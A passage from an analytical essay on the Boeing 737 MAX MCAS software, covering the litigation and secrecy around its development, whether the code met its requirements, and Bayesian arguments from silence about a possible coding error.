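| MCAS is not meant as protection against stalls | Very plausible |

They argue that the first proposition implies the second and the second implies the third. A proposition can't be more probable than something it implies, so even on a verbal scale, a grade that fell going down the table would be inconsistent. The grades in the table rise, so they pass this check.

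The method is useful in a muddled public argument because it records who said what to whom and shows where a conclusion depends on trusting somebody. It also lets Bergstra and Burgess set out a claim before anyone can settle it. They point out that with promises "one can do without providing evidence", as long as the claims are reasonable. This is also the method's main weakness, because a list of promises doesn't show which of them are true.

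The grades also don't combine. Suppose an argument needs two independent steps, both "plausible". The chance that both hold is 49 per cent ("fifty/fifty") if "plausible" means 70 per cent, but 81 per cent if it means 90 per cent. Without numbers, readers can't tell which is right, and a long chain of plausible steps can look much stronger than it is.

Bergstra and Burgess also apply their scale loosely. They call it "plausible" that Boeing chose a single vane as a compromise, then explain that they mean only that evidence is lacking either way, which "fifty/fifty" seems to describe better. After Boeing announced its fix, they raised the third proposition in the table to "true", which their scale defines as verified, although they had only inferred Boeing's beliefs from the announcement.

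The authors also reconstructed some of the promises themselves. They admit that the parties might not have made these promises exactly as written, and that promising on someone else's behalf may be a violation under Promise Theory. They also say they have no expertise in several areas, including aircraft engineering, piloting and work under DO-178C.

To get from a suspicion to a finding, they suggest a procedure for courts. A court would privately set starting odds that a given process flaw occurred. An expert would then estimate how much more likely some piece of evidence is if the flaw occurred than if it didn't, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

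new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a court might start with odds of 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, that engineers gave the software the wrong safety level. A witness then confirms a fact that is six times as likely if they did as if they didn't, which changes the odds to 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. The court needs a witness from inside the process and an expert who can defend the number six. Bergstra and Burgess say they lack the expertise to supply that number, and that without such evidence their four candidate flaws "carry no weight of proof".

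### What is still closed

Nobody has published the MCAS source code, the original software test results or the audit records. Most of the engineers who specified, wrote and tested the software have never publicly described their work.

Trade secrecy explains much of the lack of public information. The code belongs to the companies, and US law forbids federal employees from disclosing confidential business information they receive at work. The FAA and its Technical Advisory Board read records of the revised software but published only their conclusions. The passenger group FlyersRights sued for documents Boeing had submitted for the MAX's return to service, but in June 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington let the FAA withhold them.

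The rules on accident investigation keep other material private. Under Annex 13, the international standard, investigators work to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. They normally keep witness statements confidential so that people will speak freely. US law also bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. These rules are sensible for safety, but they mean that an engineer can tell investigators a great deal without any of it being published under the engineer's name.

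Lawyers for the families have seen more than the public has, because Boeing handed over documents and testimony in the Chicago litigation over the Ethiopian crash. A protective order of May 2020 restricts who may read this material. *Motion for Limited Relief from the May 4, 2020, Amended Protective Order* (de Luis, 2024) describes how hard it is to share any of it. Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died on flight 302, asked in 2022 to share material with the Justice Department. The court refused, and refused again after the department wrote in support. In February 2024 he asked to show a small set of documents to the judge in the criminal case, which Boeing also opposed.

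### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. Prosecutors charged one individual, Forkner, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, as the families' lawyer Paul Cassell recounts on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That May, the department found that Boeing had not met its compliance obligations, according to ch-aviation.

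Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. In 2025 Boeing and the Justice Department reached a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November (Fortune, 2025). He said he had no authority to refuse, but that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the dismissal on 31 March. Two weeks later the families asked all of that court's judges to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). By September, payments from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates were about to begin (Matt Ryan, AVweb, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

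Boeing itself therefore never stood trial, and prosecutors never had to present their evidence against it in court. The charge concerned what technical pilots told the FAA about MCAS, so even a trial might have revealed little about how the code was written or tested.

### The civil cases

LOT Polish Airlines sued Boeing in Seattle, claiming that Boeing had hidden the dangers of MCAS to win leases from 2016 onwards. *Polish Airline Wants 400+ Boeing Documents In Fraud Suit* (Krabbe, 2023) reports that LOT sought more than 416 unredacted documents from the congressional investigation. *Boeing Battles Bid To Depose Engineer In 737 Max Fraud Suit* (Riley, 2025) reports that Boeing resisted LOT's attempt to question a former MAX engineer under oath. According to *LOT Polish Airlines’ 737 MAX Fraud Suit Against Boeing Opens in Seattle* (Particle News), a 2023 order let LOT seek design and test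 records for MCAS.

The judge in LOT Polish Airlines' fraud suit left the dispute over Boeing's knowledge to a jury (AirlineGeeks, *Judge Keeps LOT's 737 MAX Fraud Claims Alive*, 2025). The jury cleared Boeing on 22 May 2026 (Riley, *Jury Clears Boeing In LOT Polish Airlines' 737 Fraud Suit*, 2026). LOT had to prove fraud by clear, cogent and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. *Boeing Beats LOT Polish Airlines in Historic 737 MAX Trial* (Chakraborty) reports that Boeing conceded its technical pilots had kept the wider role of MCAS from the FAA, but denied defrauding LOT in its dealings with the airline. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about the software process in either direction. LOT has not ruled out an appeal, according to Travel Radar.

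Most of the families settled on undisclosed terms, according to the Italian news agency Adnkronos in *USA, Boeing ordered to pay 29 million dollars in civil lawsuit* (2026). Boeing had agreed in 2021 to accept responsibility for compensatory damages over the Ethiopian crash, according to Hoodline (2026). Once a defendant does that, a jury only has to decide the amount, so lawyers have little reason to call the people who built the system to testify.

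Few cases have reached a verdict. According to ch-aviation, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg in November 2025, and another case settled in January 2026 just after jury selection. In May a jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American, after hearing about her life, her likely earnings and the last moments of the flight. The August trial over the death of Micheál Ryan, an Irish UN worker, lasted about ten days and ended in a $29 million award, according to *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker* (Corry, 2026). Before the trial, Law360 called it Boeing's "most evidence-packed trial yet" in *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*.

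Stumo's lawyers are also appealing to revive a claim for punitive damages, according to the Miami Herald. Such damages depend on how badly a company behaved, so a trial over them would give lawyers a strong reason to show a jury Boeing's development records.

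## Did MCAS do what it was specified to do?

On both accident flights, the flight recorder data closely match the descriptions of MCAS's logic that Boeing and the investigators published. This is a cruder check than comparing the code with its requirements, which outsiders can't do because the code isn't public.

### The recorded commands

On Lion Air flight 610, the first automatic command began when the flaps reached the up position. It moved the stabilizer 2.3 degrees in ten seconds, close to a full low-speed command of 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. The commands stopped after the captain extended the flaps again and resumed once the flaps were back up, as the published logic requires.

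The last minute of the flight allows a finer check. MCAS should issue a new command five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch if the measured angle of attack is still high. The recorder data that KNKT published give the length of each gap between commands. Each gap, minus the time the first officer spent trimming, should be about five seconds.

| Automatic trim ends | Next command begins | Gap | First officer's trimming | Time left over |
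|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:08 | 06:31:15 | 7 s | 1 s | 6 s |
| 06:31:18 | 06:31:27 | 9 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| 06:31:35 | 06:31:43 | 8 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| 06:31:47 | 06:31:53 | 6 s | 2 s | 4 s |

The published times are in whole seconds, so errors of a second either way are unsurprising, and the average is exactly five.

MCAS acted on the faulty left vane on both flight 043 and flight 610, although the two computers normally take turns as master. The aircraft spent the night on the ground between the two flights, and an overnight shutdown would explain the repeat because it would have made the left computer master again.

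On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS issued no commands while the autopilot was engaged and four after it disengaged, which also fits the specification. An April 2019 essay on the MAX by *Embedded Artistry*, a website about software for electronic devices, left open the possibility of a second software fault, because some pilots had reported trouble with the autopilot on, when MCAS should be inactive. Those reports came from other flights, and nothing in the two accident recordings resembles the trouble they describe.

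The detailed descriptions of MCAS's logic came out after the first crash, and Boeing supplied much of the information in them. A match with the recorder data therefore shows only that the code did what Boeing later said it did. We need documents from before the crashes to tell whether it did what Boeing had originally specified.

### What Boeing's engineers expected in 2016

Congressional investigators obtained some of these documents. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot experienced repeated MCAS commands on 13 June 2016, less than three months after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. He was flying at about 1.13 times the stalling speed, and MCAS reversed whatever trim he put in. An engineer who looked at the data complained of "ratchiness", and the test team logged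 the behaviour as a "squawk", the industry term for a reported problem.

Another engineer asked whether this was a safety or certification issue. A colleague thought it wasn't a safety issue, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could eventually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

The squawk was discussed at a review meeting on 22 June. According to the minutes, the participants found "No real requirement violation" and chose an easy fix, raising the angle of attack at which MCAS would activate. They also discussed what would happen if a sensor failed high and caused MCAS to move the stabilizer. They expected the failure to trigger other systems too, such as the stick shaker, thought the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and decided against a redesign.

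These minutes are better evidence than the recorder data because they show that Boeing staff had seen MCAS trim repeatedly against a pilot, compared this with the requirements, and found no breach. In December 2018 Boeing also told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated unintended activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation.

In the comments under the security expert Bruce Schneier's *Excellent Analysis of the Boeing 737 Max Software Problems* (2019), a programmer writing as MarkH thought the software team had probably built a faulty design correctly. He allowed that the restart after a few seconds might have surprised the system's designers, but it didn't surprise the people at the June 2016 meeting.

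One email from that month suggests otherwise. On 15 June an engineer asked what MCAS would do with a faulty angle of attack or Mach number, and a colleague replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". If that was a requirement, the code violated it on both flights. More likely, the colleague meant faults that the aircraft can detect, such as a broken wire, and not a vane that reads too high through intact wiring. Participants in the meeting a week later discussed this kind of vane failure and expected the stabilizer to move, so they didn't think a shutdown requirement covered it.

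### The investigators' wording and Boeing's remedy

The accident reports describe MCAS as responding to bad data. In a passage quoted by the House committee, KNKT traces the Lion Air accident to a single failure, the high bias in the vane. It lists MCAS activation among the effects, along with the stick shaker, which was also working as designed on a false reading. The Ethiopian investigators describe the probable cause in a similar way. The NTSB used "unintended MCAS operation" to mean activation when flight conditions didn't require it, and criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

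The simulator sessions are weaker evidence that MCAS followed its specification. Investigators put the same sensor fault into Boeing's engineering simulator and got the same behaviour, so a defect peculiar to one aircraft's computer can't explain the crashes. But if the simulator ran the production code, it would have reproduced a coding error too.

Boeing changed the logic of MCAS so that it compares both vanes and issues one command per high-angle event. If the code had simply departed from good requirements, Boeing could have corrected the code and left the requirements alone. Bergstra and Burgess infer from this that Boeing thought the problem was in the design of the algorithm, not its implementation. The change is strong evidence of a requirement error but weaker evidence against a coding error, because Boeing could have quietly repaired one in the same update.

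Taken together, the evidence makes it very likely that the code followed the requirements that the programmers received.

### The requirements above the software

The House committee nevertheless concluded that MCAS "failed to meet" Boeing's own design requirements. It was using a different document, the "coordination sheets" that Boeing's engineers kept for MCAS. The engineers revised these several times between 2015 and 2018, and the committee published two versions, from March 2016 and June 2018. The requirements from the aerodynamics engineers include "MCAS shall not interfere with dive recovery" and a ban on "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane".

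MCAS did badly against these requirements. At a hearing in October 2019, John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, said that when crews did not trim against MCAS as Boeing had assumed they would, it put the aircraft into a dive from which they could not recover. The committee treated this as an admission that MCAS had missed at least one of them.

That is a natural reading, but the engineers may have had a narrower case in mind. A pilot recovering from a dive pulls back hard, which raises the angle of attack, so MCAS could activate and push the nose down during the recovery even with working sensors. If the requirement covers only this case, the crashes didn't violate it, because MCAS was acting on false readings. But the published wording has no such restriction, and a safety requirement that doesn't apply when a sensor fails provides little protection.

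The requirement that MCAS have no objectionable interaction with piloting has a similar problem. It was already in the March 2016 sheet when, in June, a test pilot logged a complaint that MCAS was undoing his trim. That sounds like an objectionable interaction, but the review meeting found no real violation, perhaps because its participants were thinking of certification rules and numerical limits, while "objectionable" is a matter of judgement.

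A programmer can't implement "shall not interfere with dive recovery" directly, because whether MCAS interferes depends on the aircraft's speed, the stabilizer's position and how hard the pilot can pull. Someone has to turn the requirement into a rule about commands, such as a limit on total movement. Boeing limited each command but not the total, so two commands could use up the full nose-down travel. According to the sheets, Boeing tested pilots' reactions to a simulated runaway stabilizer only in windup turns, not in dive recoveries.

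Whether MCAS worked "as specified" therefore depends on which specification we mean:

| Level | Example | On the accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the aircraft | The force on the column must keep rising as a manoeuvre tightens | Not at issue, because neither aircraft was in such a manoeuvre when MCAS activated |
| Requirements on MCAS as a whole | MCAS must not interfere with dive recovery | Broken, unless the requirement assumes working sensors |
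| Control law given to programmers | Trim nose-down when the measured angle is high; repeat five seconds after the pilot stops trimming | Met, as far as the recordings show |
| Code | Instructions that carry out the control law | Probably correct, but unpublished |

The requirement error lies between the second and third rows. Engineers wrote a sensible requirement for MCAS as a whole and then a control law that could violate it. According to Embedded Artistry's summary of Boeing's announcement, Boeing promised that the revised MCAS would never command more stabilizer movement than the crew could counteract by pulling on the column. This is close to the old requirement on dives, but stated in a way that engineers can quantify.

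Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that he was responsible for the requirements, but that when he signed off on MCAS he did not know it used a single angle-of-attack vane or could activate repeatedly. MCAS could therefore match its written control law and still differ from what he thought he had approved.

Two posts on a web forum about AI safety use MCAS as an example of a system that pursues its programmed goal against its operators. One writer contrasts it with cruise control, which switches off when the driver brakes. The other argues that MCAS did what its designers wanted and killed people because its sensor data were wrong. Both writers assume that the control law was the goal, but the designers had also written that MCAS must not interfere with dive recovery, so it failed by their own requirements. Saying that MCAS fought the pilots can also mislead,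 because it contained no model of what they were trying to do, only a rule about a switch and a timer.

### Was it a software failure?

The people who argued publicly about this label mostly agreed that the programmers had built what they were asked to build, but disagreed about whether that excuses them.

Gregory Travis, a software engineer and private pilot, made the best-known case against Boeing's software in *IEEE Spectrum* in April 2019. The House committee quotes his three "strikes": Boeing built an unstable airframe, tried to mask the instability with software, and let that software rely on failure-prone sensors without cross-checking them. Schneier recommended the article on his blog, where Travis commented that he had first attributed the use of a single sensor to incompetence, but had come to see it as a deliberate decision, driven by the demand that pilots should need no new training.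 He asked whether the programmers could defend themselves by saying that they had followed orders, and when they have a duty to disobey an order that would clearly cause so much harm.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, took the opposite view. According to Bergstra and Burgess, he held that even if a software update solved the MAX's problems, there would be no reason to assume that the original software engineers had made mistakes, mainly because they are not responsible for spotting flaws in the system design.

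Ladkin is right about the formal division of work, since DO-178 doesn't ask programmers to judge the system requirements they receive. But Travis is arguing about a moral duty that exists whatever the guideline says, so citing the guideline doesn't answer him.

But his argument depends on the word "clearly". A programmer could see from the requirements that MCAS read one vane. To see that this was deadly, the programmer would also have needed to know how far the stabilizer could overpower the elevators, how pilots would react to several alarms at once, and whether they could turn the hand wheel at high speed. MarkH, who had been programming for nearly fifty years, said that he would have objected to the single sensor. He added that most people who write avionics code lack the expertise of the system engineers, and imagined a worried programmer being told that the system team had already analysed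 the question and that a sensor failure was easy to contain.

Boeing engineers asked about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, and their colleagues reassured them. These engineers worked for the company that set the requirements, and at least one of them was authorised to act for the FAA. A programmer at a supplier would have had less influence, so an objection from one would probably have failed too. Any duty to object would remain, but the programmers' silence, if they were silent, is a poor explanation of the crashes. Nobody has published what the programmers knew or whether they asked about these problems.

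Travis and his critics also disagree about whether the airframe is dynamically unstable, as he claims. MarkH replied that jet airliners have used automatic systems to correct their handling for about sixty years, and that nobody had yet shown the MAX's tendency to pitch up to be too severe for a properly built system to correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's simulator session without MCAS gives MarkH some support, but it covered high-speed windup turns, not slow flight near the stall, where Boeing later gave MCAS most of its power.

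Johnston and Harris, in a 2019 paper that Bergstra and Burgess discuss, concluded that the affair was too complex to call a software engineering problem. Rozi Harris also reviewed a draft of Embedded Artistry's essay, which makes a similar argument. It traces the crashes to Boeing's wish to keep the old airframe, catch up with Airbus and avoid retraining pilots, and calls the result a systems engineering problem, with MCAS as a "software band-aid". A column in Communications of the ACM calls the affair "primarily a failure of management".

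Bergstra and Burgess think complexity is too easy an explanation. In their view, Johnston and Harris describe in detail a case of feature interaction, where features that work separately behave badly in combination. For example, a blocked caller can get through because someone else's phone forwards the call. Software engineers have studied such problems for decades, and Bergstra and Burgess think engineers must always look out for them.

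For the MAX, their first paper lists MCAS's repeated commands, its reliance on a single vane, the disabled column cutoff and the missing warning that the vanes disagreed. It also says that the hand wheel, slightly smaller than on the NG, could be too hard to turn if pilots started late, and that pilots' simulators did not reproduce MCAS.

This describes the accidents well, but it is a less convincing reason to call them a software failure, because the wheel is hardware and the simulators are a matter of training. Catching the interaction would have required a view of the whole aircraft, which Boeing had and its software supplier probably did not. Bergstra and Burgess partly accept this in their second paper. They write that the software engineers may have had no way of knowing that the wheel was a poor last resort, and they assign that responsibility to the people who put the aircraft together.

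The dispute with Johnston and Harris is therefore mostly about what counts as software engineering, and either side could adopt the other's label without changing its account of events. MCAS was a software engineering failure if the field includes deciding what the software should do and checking how that fits with everything around it, but not if the field begins when the requirements arrive.

The label matters in practice to an argument by Bryan Choi, a law professor. As Bergstra and Burgess summarise him, he considers the MCAS software engineering flawed and uses the case to argue that US law should treat writing safety-critical software as a profession. They object that he hasn't supported the premise, and the evidence on conformity supports them if "software engineering" means the programmers' work. Making programming a legal profession might give someone in Travis's scenario stronger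 grounds for refusing an order. But the published requirements for MCAS came from Boeing's aerodynamics engineers, and a duty that applied only to people who write code would not have covered them.

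## Would a coding error have become public?

In January 2020, Bergstra and Burgess dismissed the possibility of a coding error in MCAS, writing that a straightforward implementation error "would certainly have reached the media by now". They could not see the minutes and emails that now make such an error look unlikely, because the House committee did not publish them until September.

They offer no argument for this, and their own papers give reasons to doubt the word "certainly". They had no account from Boeing's software engineers. Their first paper contrasts open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, with flight systems, where outsiders have to trust vague promises and rely on reporters who may distort what they pass on. In a footnote to the second paper, they admit that they start out loyal to software engineers and want convincing arguments before they accept that software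 engineering was at fault.

The claim covers only an implementation error "in a context with adequate specifications for MCAS". The specifications weren't adequate, so the claim, read literally, leaves out a coding error on top of bad requirements, which is the possibility that matters here. A broader reading that includes such errors is more useful. It isn't unreasonable either, since people often conclude that something didn't happen because they would have heard about it.

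### When silence is evidence

Philosophers call this an argument from silence. Sanford Goldberg analysed the everyday version in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). His account depends on epistemic coverage, meaning how well a source keeps someone informed about a subject. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* describes coverage as good when, for a high proportion of possible facts, the person has evidence of the fact from the source if and only if it is true.

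Goldberg gives five conditions for drawing a conclusion from silence. Here is how they apply to a coding error in MCAS in January 2020.

| Condition | Did it hold? |
|---|---|
| Somebody is disposed to report such things | Yes: reporters, investigators and regulators |
| They would reliably find and report the truth | Probably, if the error caused the crashes; much less clear otherwise |
| They have had enough time | Less than 15 months had passed since the first crash |
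| They have reported nothing | Yes |
| The person drawing the conclusion would have come across a report | Doubtful for Bergstra and Burgess |

The last row points to a weakness in the paper, which omits the two documents most likely to have mentioned a coding error, KNKT's final report and the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Neither reports one, so the paper's conclusion still holds, but it was poorly supported without them.

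Timothy McGrew, another philosopher, studied how historians use the argument, for instance when an ancient author fails to mention an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out McGrew's three questions. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is a written record? If there was a record, how likely is it that it survived and that historians know of it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough estimate of how likely we would be to have the evidence.

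The product of the three probabilities falls quickly as each one drops. Suppose a historian initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the event never happened. If each of the three probabilities is 90 per cent, the silence raises that chance to 79 per cent. If each is 67 per cent, the silence raises it only to 59 per cent.

Milstead then considers a case that depends on the silence of two people. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentioned Papias referring to them. This argument depends on six conditions, three about Papias and three about Eusebius. Eusebius's silence is still some evidence if each condition is 95 per cent likely to hold, but almost none if each is 60 per cent likely.

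Newspaper readers in 2020 were in much the same position as Cassels. For them to learn of a coding error, a programmer or investigator had to notice it and record or mention it, and word of it had to get out of the company. Then a reporter had to hear of it, understand it and publish it where they would see it.

A post on Econlib, an economics website, argues that silence is informative when people who know something gain by speaking and people who don't know gain by keeping quiet. A student who leaves an exam answer blank probably doesn't know it, because writing it down would have earned marks. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models a silent source as balancing what it wants its audience to believe against outside constraints on what it can say. Engineers at Boeing and its supplier faced many such constraints, including confidentiality agreements and company lawyers.

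### The formula

Let p be the probability that a coding error exists, before anyone considers the silence. Let s be the chance that, if it exists, somebody would have published it by a given date. Then:

P(error | silence) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the probability that there is an error and nobody has published it. The denominator adds the probability that there is no error, in which case there is nothing to publish. The formula leaves out false reports, which is a simplification, as the events of June 2019 will show.

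| Chance of publication by then (s) | Starting from p = 10% | Starting from p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) applies the same kind of reasoning to the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In the formula above, the motto is strictly true only when s is zero. If a coding error had any chance of being made public, the lack of a public report is some evidence against one, though possibly very weak evidence.

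"Certainly" corresponds to the bottom row, where the silence rules out an error, however likely one seemed beforehand. Bergstra and Burgess didn't need so strong a claim. Starting from 10 per cent, an s of about 0.91 brings the probability of an error below 1 per cent. The question is then whether s was anywhere near 0.9 in January 2020, which depends on who was looking for an error and who would have disclosed one.

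### Who would have found it, and who would have said so

According to the FAA, KNKT investigators, with help from Australia and Singapore, made a preliminary analysis of the Lion Air flight recorder data and shared it with the agency on 4 November 2018, six days after the crash. The FAA and Boeing then compared the stabilizer's movements with the MCAS control law and found them consistent with repeated activation. If MCAS had trimmed with the flaps down, or kept trimming for twenty seconds, this comparison would probably have revealed the error. A small error, such as one in the table of limits, could have gone unnoticed. Boeing also knew the control law much better than anyone checking its work.

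Regulators put in far more hours. By August 2020 the FAA had spent more than 60,000 hours on the MAX, with more than 40 people working on it full time. It had done about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. But some of this work came after January 2020, and most of it concerned the new software. An engineer approving new software has little reason to look for mistakes in the code it replaces. Foreign regulators made their own findings, but the FAA says they were all reviewing identical data from Boeing, so those findings were not fully independent of one another.

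The programmers at Collins were the most likely to find a mistake, because they had to work through the old code to change it, but they also had the least to gain from announcing one.

A coding error by its supplier, Collins, would have been a much better explanation for Boeing than the actual one, that its own engineers specified the fatal behaviour. Bergstra and Burgess note in their first paper that Boeing initially pointed to pilot error, and that its chief executive later denied that the designers had missed anything. Boeing would therefore have been tempted to mention a supplier's bug, although it had reasons to hold back, since it was answerable to the FAA for the supplier's work and needed the same supplier to write the fix. Still, of everything left unsaid in public, Boeing's failure to blame Collins is probably the strongest evidence against a coding error, at least one that caused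 the crashes.

Lawyers for the families would have welcomed a second defendant. But Bergstra and Burgess themselves point out that the parties to a lawsuit may agree on how to share responsibility without investigating what went wrong in the software. Settlements and the secrecy of the Chicago documents would also have kept most of what the lawyers learned out of the newspapers.

Reporters would have had good reason to publish a coding error. The Seattle Times won a 2020 Pulitzer Prize for MAX coverage that "exposed design flaws" (Pulitzer Prizes, *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*), and a coding error would have been just as good a story and easier to explain. But the paper's sources knew about hazard ratings and certification, and its reporters couldn't have published a coding error that no source had seen.

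Information about a coding error could also become public through public records, but slowly. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* is a web page of records that people have requested three or more times, or that the agency judges to be of enough public interest. A record appears there only if people know to ask for it or the FAA decides to post it.

### The computer fault of June 2019

One case is a good test of how fast a newly found problem in the MAX's flight control computer could become public. In June 2019, FAA pilots were testing failures in a Boeing simulator. On 26 June, Boeing (2019) announced that the FAA had identified an additional software requirement, which would address "a potential source of uncommanded stabilizer motion". UPI (2019) reported that the FAA called it a "potential risk" and did not elaborate. That morning, Boeing's chief executive was still predicting that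 the aircraft could return to service by the end of the summer.

Reporters published more details within hours. *FAA pilots find new flaw with Boeing 737 Max* (Youn, Kerley and colleagues, 2019) cited two sources who traced the flaw to the way the computer processed data, and reported that the simulated flight had taken place the previous week. The Air Current, an aviation news site that also had two sources, reported that a deliberately broken microprocessor had become overwhelmed with data and that the pilot had found the electric trim switches unresponsive.

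A more accurate account appeared five weeks later in *Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* (Gates, 2019). It reported that the pilots were testing 33 scenarios that might follow from a rare fault in the microprocessor. A neutron from cosmic radiation can strike a memory cell and flip a bit, changing a 1 to a 0 or the reverse. The testers flipped five bits at once and treated this as a single fault. With the two crashes in mind, they chose the bits that would cause the most trouble.

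In one scenario, the first bit indicated that MCAS was active when it wasn't. This disabled the control column's cutoff, as a real activation would have. A second bit made the stabilizer push the nose down, and the other three added complications. MCAS never activated, but the pilots faced a situation very similar to that of the accident crews.

All three pilots recovered the first time, using the runaway stabilizer procedure, but they thought the recovery had taken too long. They flew the scenario again and deliberately let the fault run before reacting. One pilot lost the aircraft. An FAA source said that pilot's background was the most representative of an ordinary airline captain. Boeing had rated the failure "major" because it assumed the crew could deal with it. The rating went up to "catastrophic", and the rules don't allow a single fault to have a catastrophic result.

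The testers introduced this fault on purpose, and it exposed a weakness in the design or requirements, not a coding error. As Gates explains, a flipped bit can corrupt the output even when the code is right and the inputs are correct. The computer lacked protection against that corruption. One common method is to have a second processor check the first. Dwight Schaeffer, a former senior manager in Boeing's own electronics division, told Gates that his group had always built such protection into its software. The old "major" rating helps explain how the omission got through.

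The person who described the test to Gates also said that the early reports of an overwhelmed processor were wrong. So for about five weeks, a careful newspaper reader could have believed that the FAA had found a bug in the code. The formula leaves out false reports of this kind. A missing warning about disagreeing vanes, which belonged to the display software, caused similar confusion. Because the media are so quick to report things that resemble a coding error, their silence about one is a little more informative, but a headline about a "software glitch" is weaker evidence that one exists.

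The episode also shows that the delay lies in finding a fault. News of this one got out within about a week of the test, even though the sources were supposed to keep quiet. But airlines had been flying the MAX since 2017, and the computer had relied on one channel at a time since the 737-300 in the 1980s. Nobody found the fault until the FAA went looking with the crashes in mind. The particular scenario needed MCAS, so it couldn't have come up on the older aircraft, and the fault had never occurred in 200 million flight hours on the same computer.

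In McGrew's terms, it was very likely by mid-2019 that someone would report a known problem, but the chance that anyone had noticed a problem depended entirely on whether somebody had thought to look for it.

### A fast case and a slow one

Two software failures from elsewhere give an idea of how widely s can vary.

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operated by JetBlue suddenly pitched down on a flight from Cancún to Newark, injuring passengers, and the crew diverted to Tampa. On 28 November, 29 days later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depended on. The same day, Europe's aviation regulator ordered airlines to correct the problem in the elevator aileron computer before carrying passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, and most needed only a return to the previous software version.

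Thales, which makes the computer, also responded quickly, saying that the function in question depended on software it was not responsible for. Boeing's supplier would have had good reason to make a similar statement if anyone had accused it of a coding error.

The announcements told airlines which software version to remove, but not whether its programmers had departed from their requirements or whether the requirements had specified too little protection against radiation. Even in this very fast case, outsiders learned that the software was at fault long before they could tell what kind of error it was.

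Errors in Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, were slow to become public. The system sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers for theft and false accounting, and some went to prison. Fujitsu, the supplier, kept an internal log of known errors. The magazine Computer Weekly published the branch managers' complaints in 2009. On 16 December 2019, the High Court in London ruled that bugs had caused false shortfalls. This was about 20 years after installation began and a month before Bergstra and Burgess dated their second paper.

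In 2005, the lack of public reports of serious bugs in Horizon was not good evidence that there were none, even though the system had thousands of users and people were going to court over its figures. The people who could see the errors worked for the supplier, and those harmed by them couldn't examine the code and looked guilty.

The two cases differ mainly in what the error forced other people to do. A regulator can't secretly make airlines change the software on thousands of aircraft. Horizon's errors looked like somebody else's fault, so the Post Office could keep using the system. Something similar happened to a lesser degree with the MAX. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA looked at flight 043, whose crew had landed safely, and concluded that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures. The second crash ended that reasoning within days.

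If a coding error had made MCAS push the nose down, the MAX would be much closer to the Airbus case, because the planes had flight recorders, several governments were involved, and nobody could return the grounded fleet to service without explaining the crashes. An error that did no visible harm would be closer to Horizon, because the code and the error logs stayed with the companies. Known cases also make publication look more likely than it is, because a software error that has never come out can't serve as an example.

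### Three claims about the code

"There was no coding error" can mean at least three things, and the absence of public reports of one supports them to very different degrees. Nobody has measured this support, so the figures below are guesses, chosen to show how the argument weakens as the claim gets broader.

| Claim | Starting chance of an error (p) | Chance of publication by January 2020 (s) | Chance of an error, given silence |
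|---|---|---|---|
| No coding error caused the activations | 10% | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| MCAS contains no coding error | 20% | 0.5 | 11% |
| The flight control computer contains no coding error | 80% | 0.1 | 78% |

The narrowest claim is well supported. An error that caused the activations would have affected the movements that investigators, the FAA and Boeing were comparing with the control law, and Boeing would have had a motive to mention it. The case has become stronger since January 2020, as Congress, prosecutors and LOT's lawyers have all examined Boeing's records and no coding error in the original MCAS has come out. Even if all this raised s only to 0.97, the remaining chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

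An error in MCAS that played no part in the crashes is harder to rule out. If a programmer had made the five-second timer run slightly long, the pilots would not have noticed, and the recorder data published in whole seconds might not show it. Boeing then removed the timer because the revised MCAS no longer resets when a pilot uses the trim switch. That change would have eliminated a mistake in the timer without anyone having to fix or disclose it.

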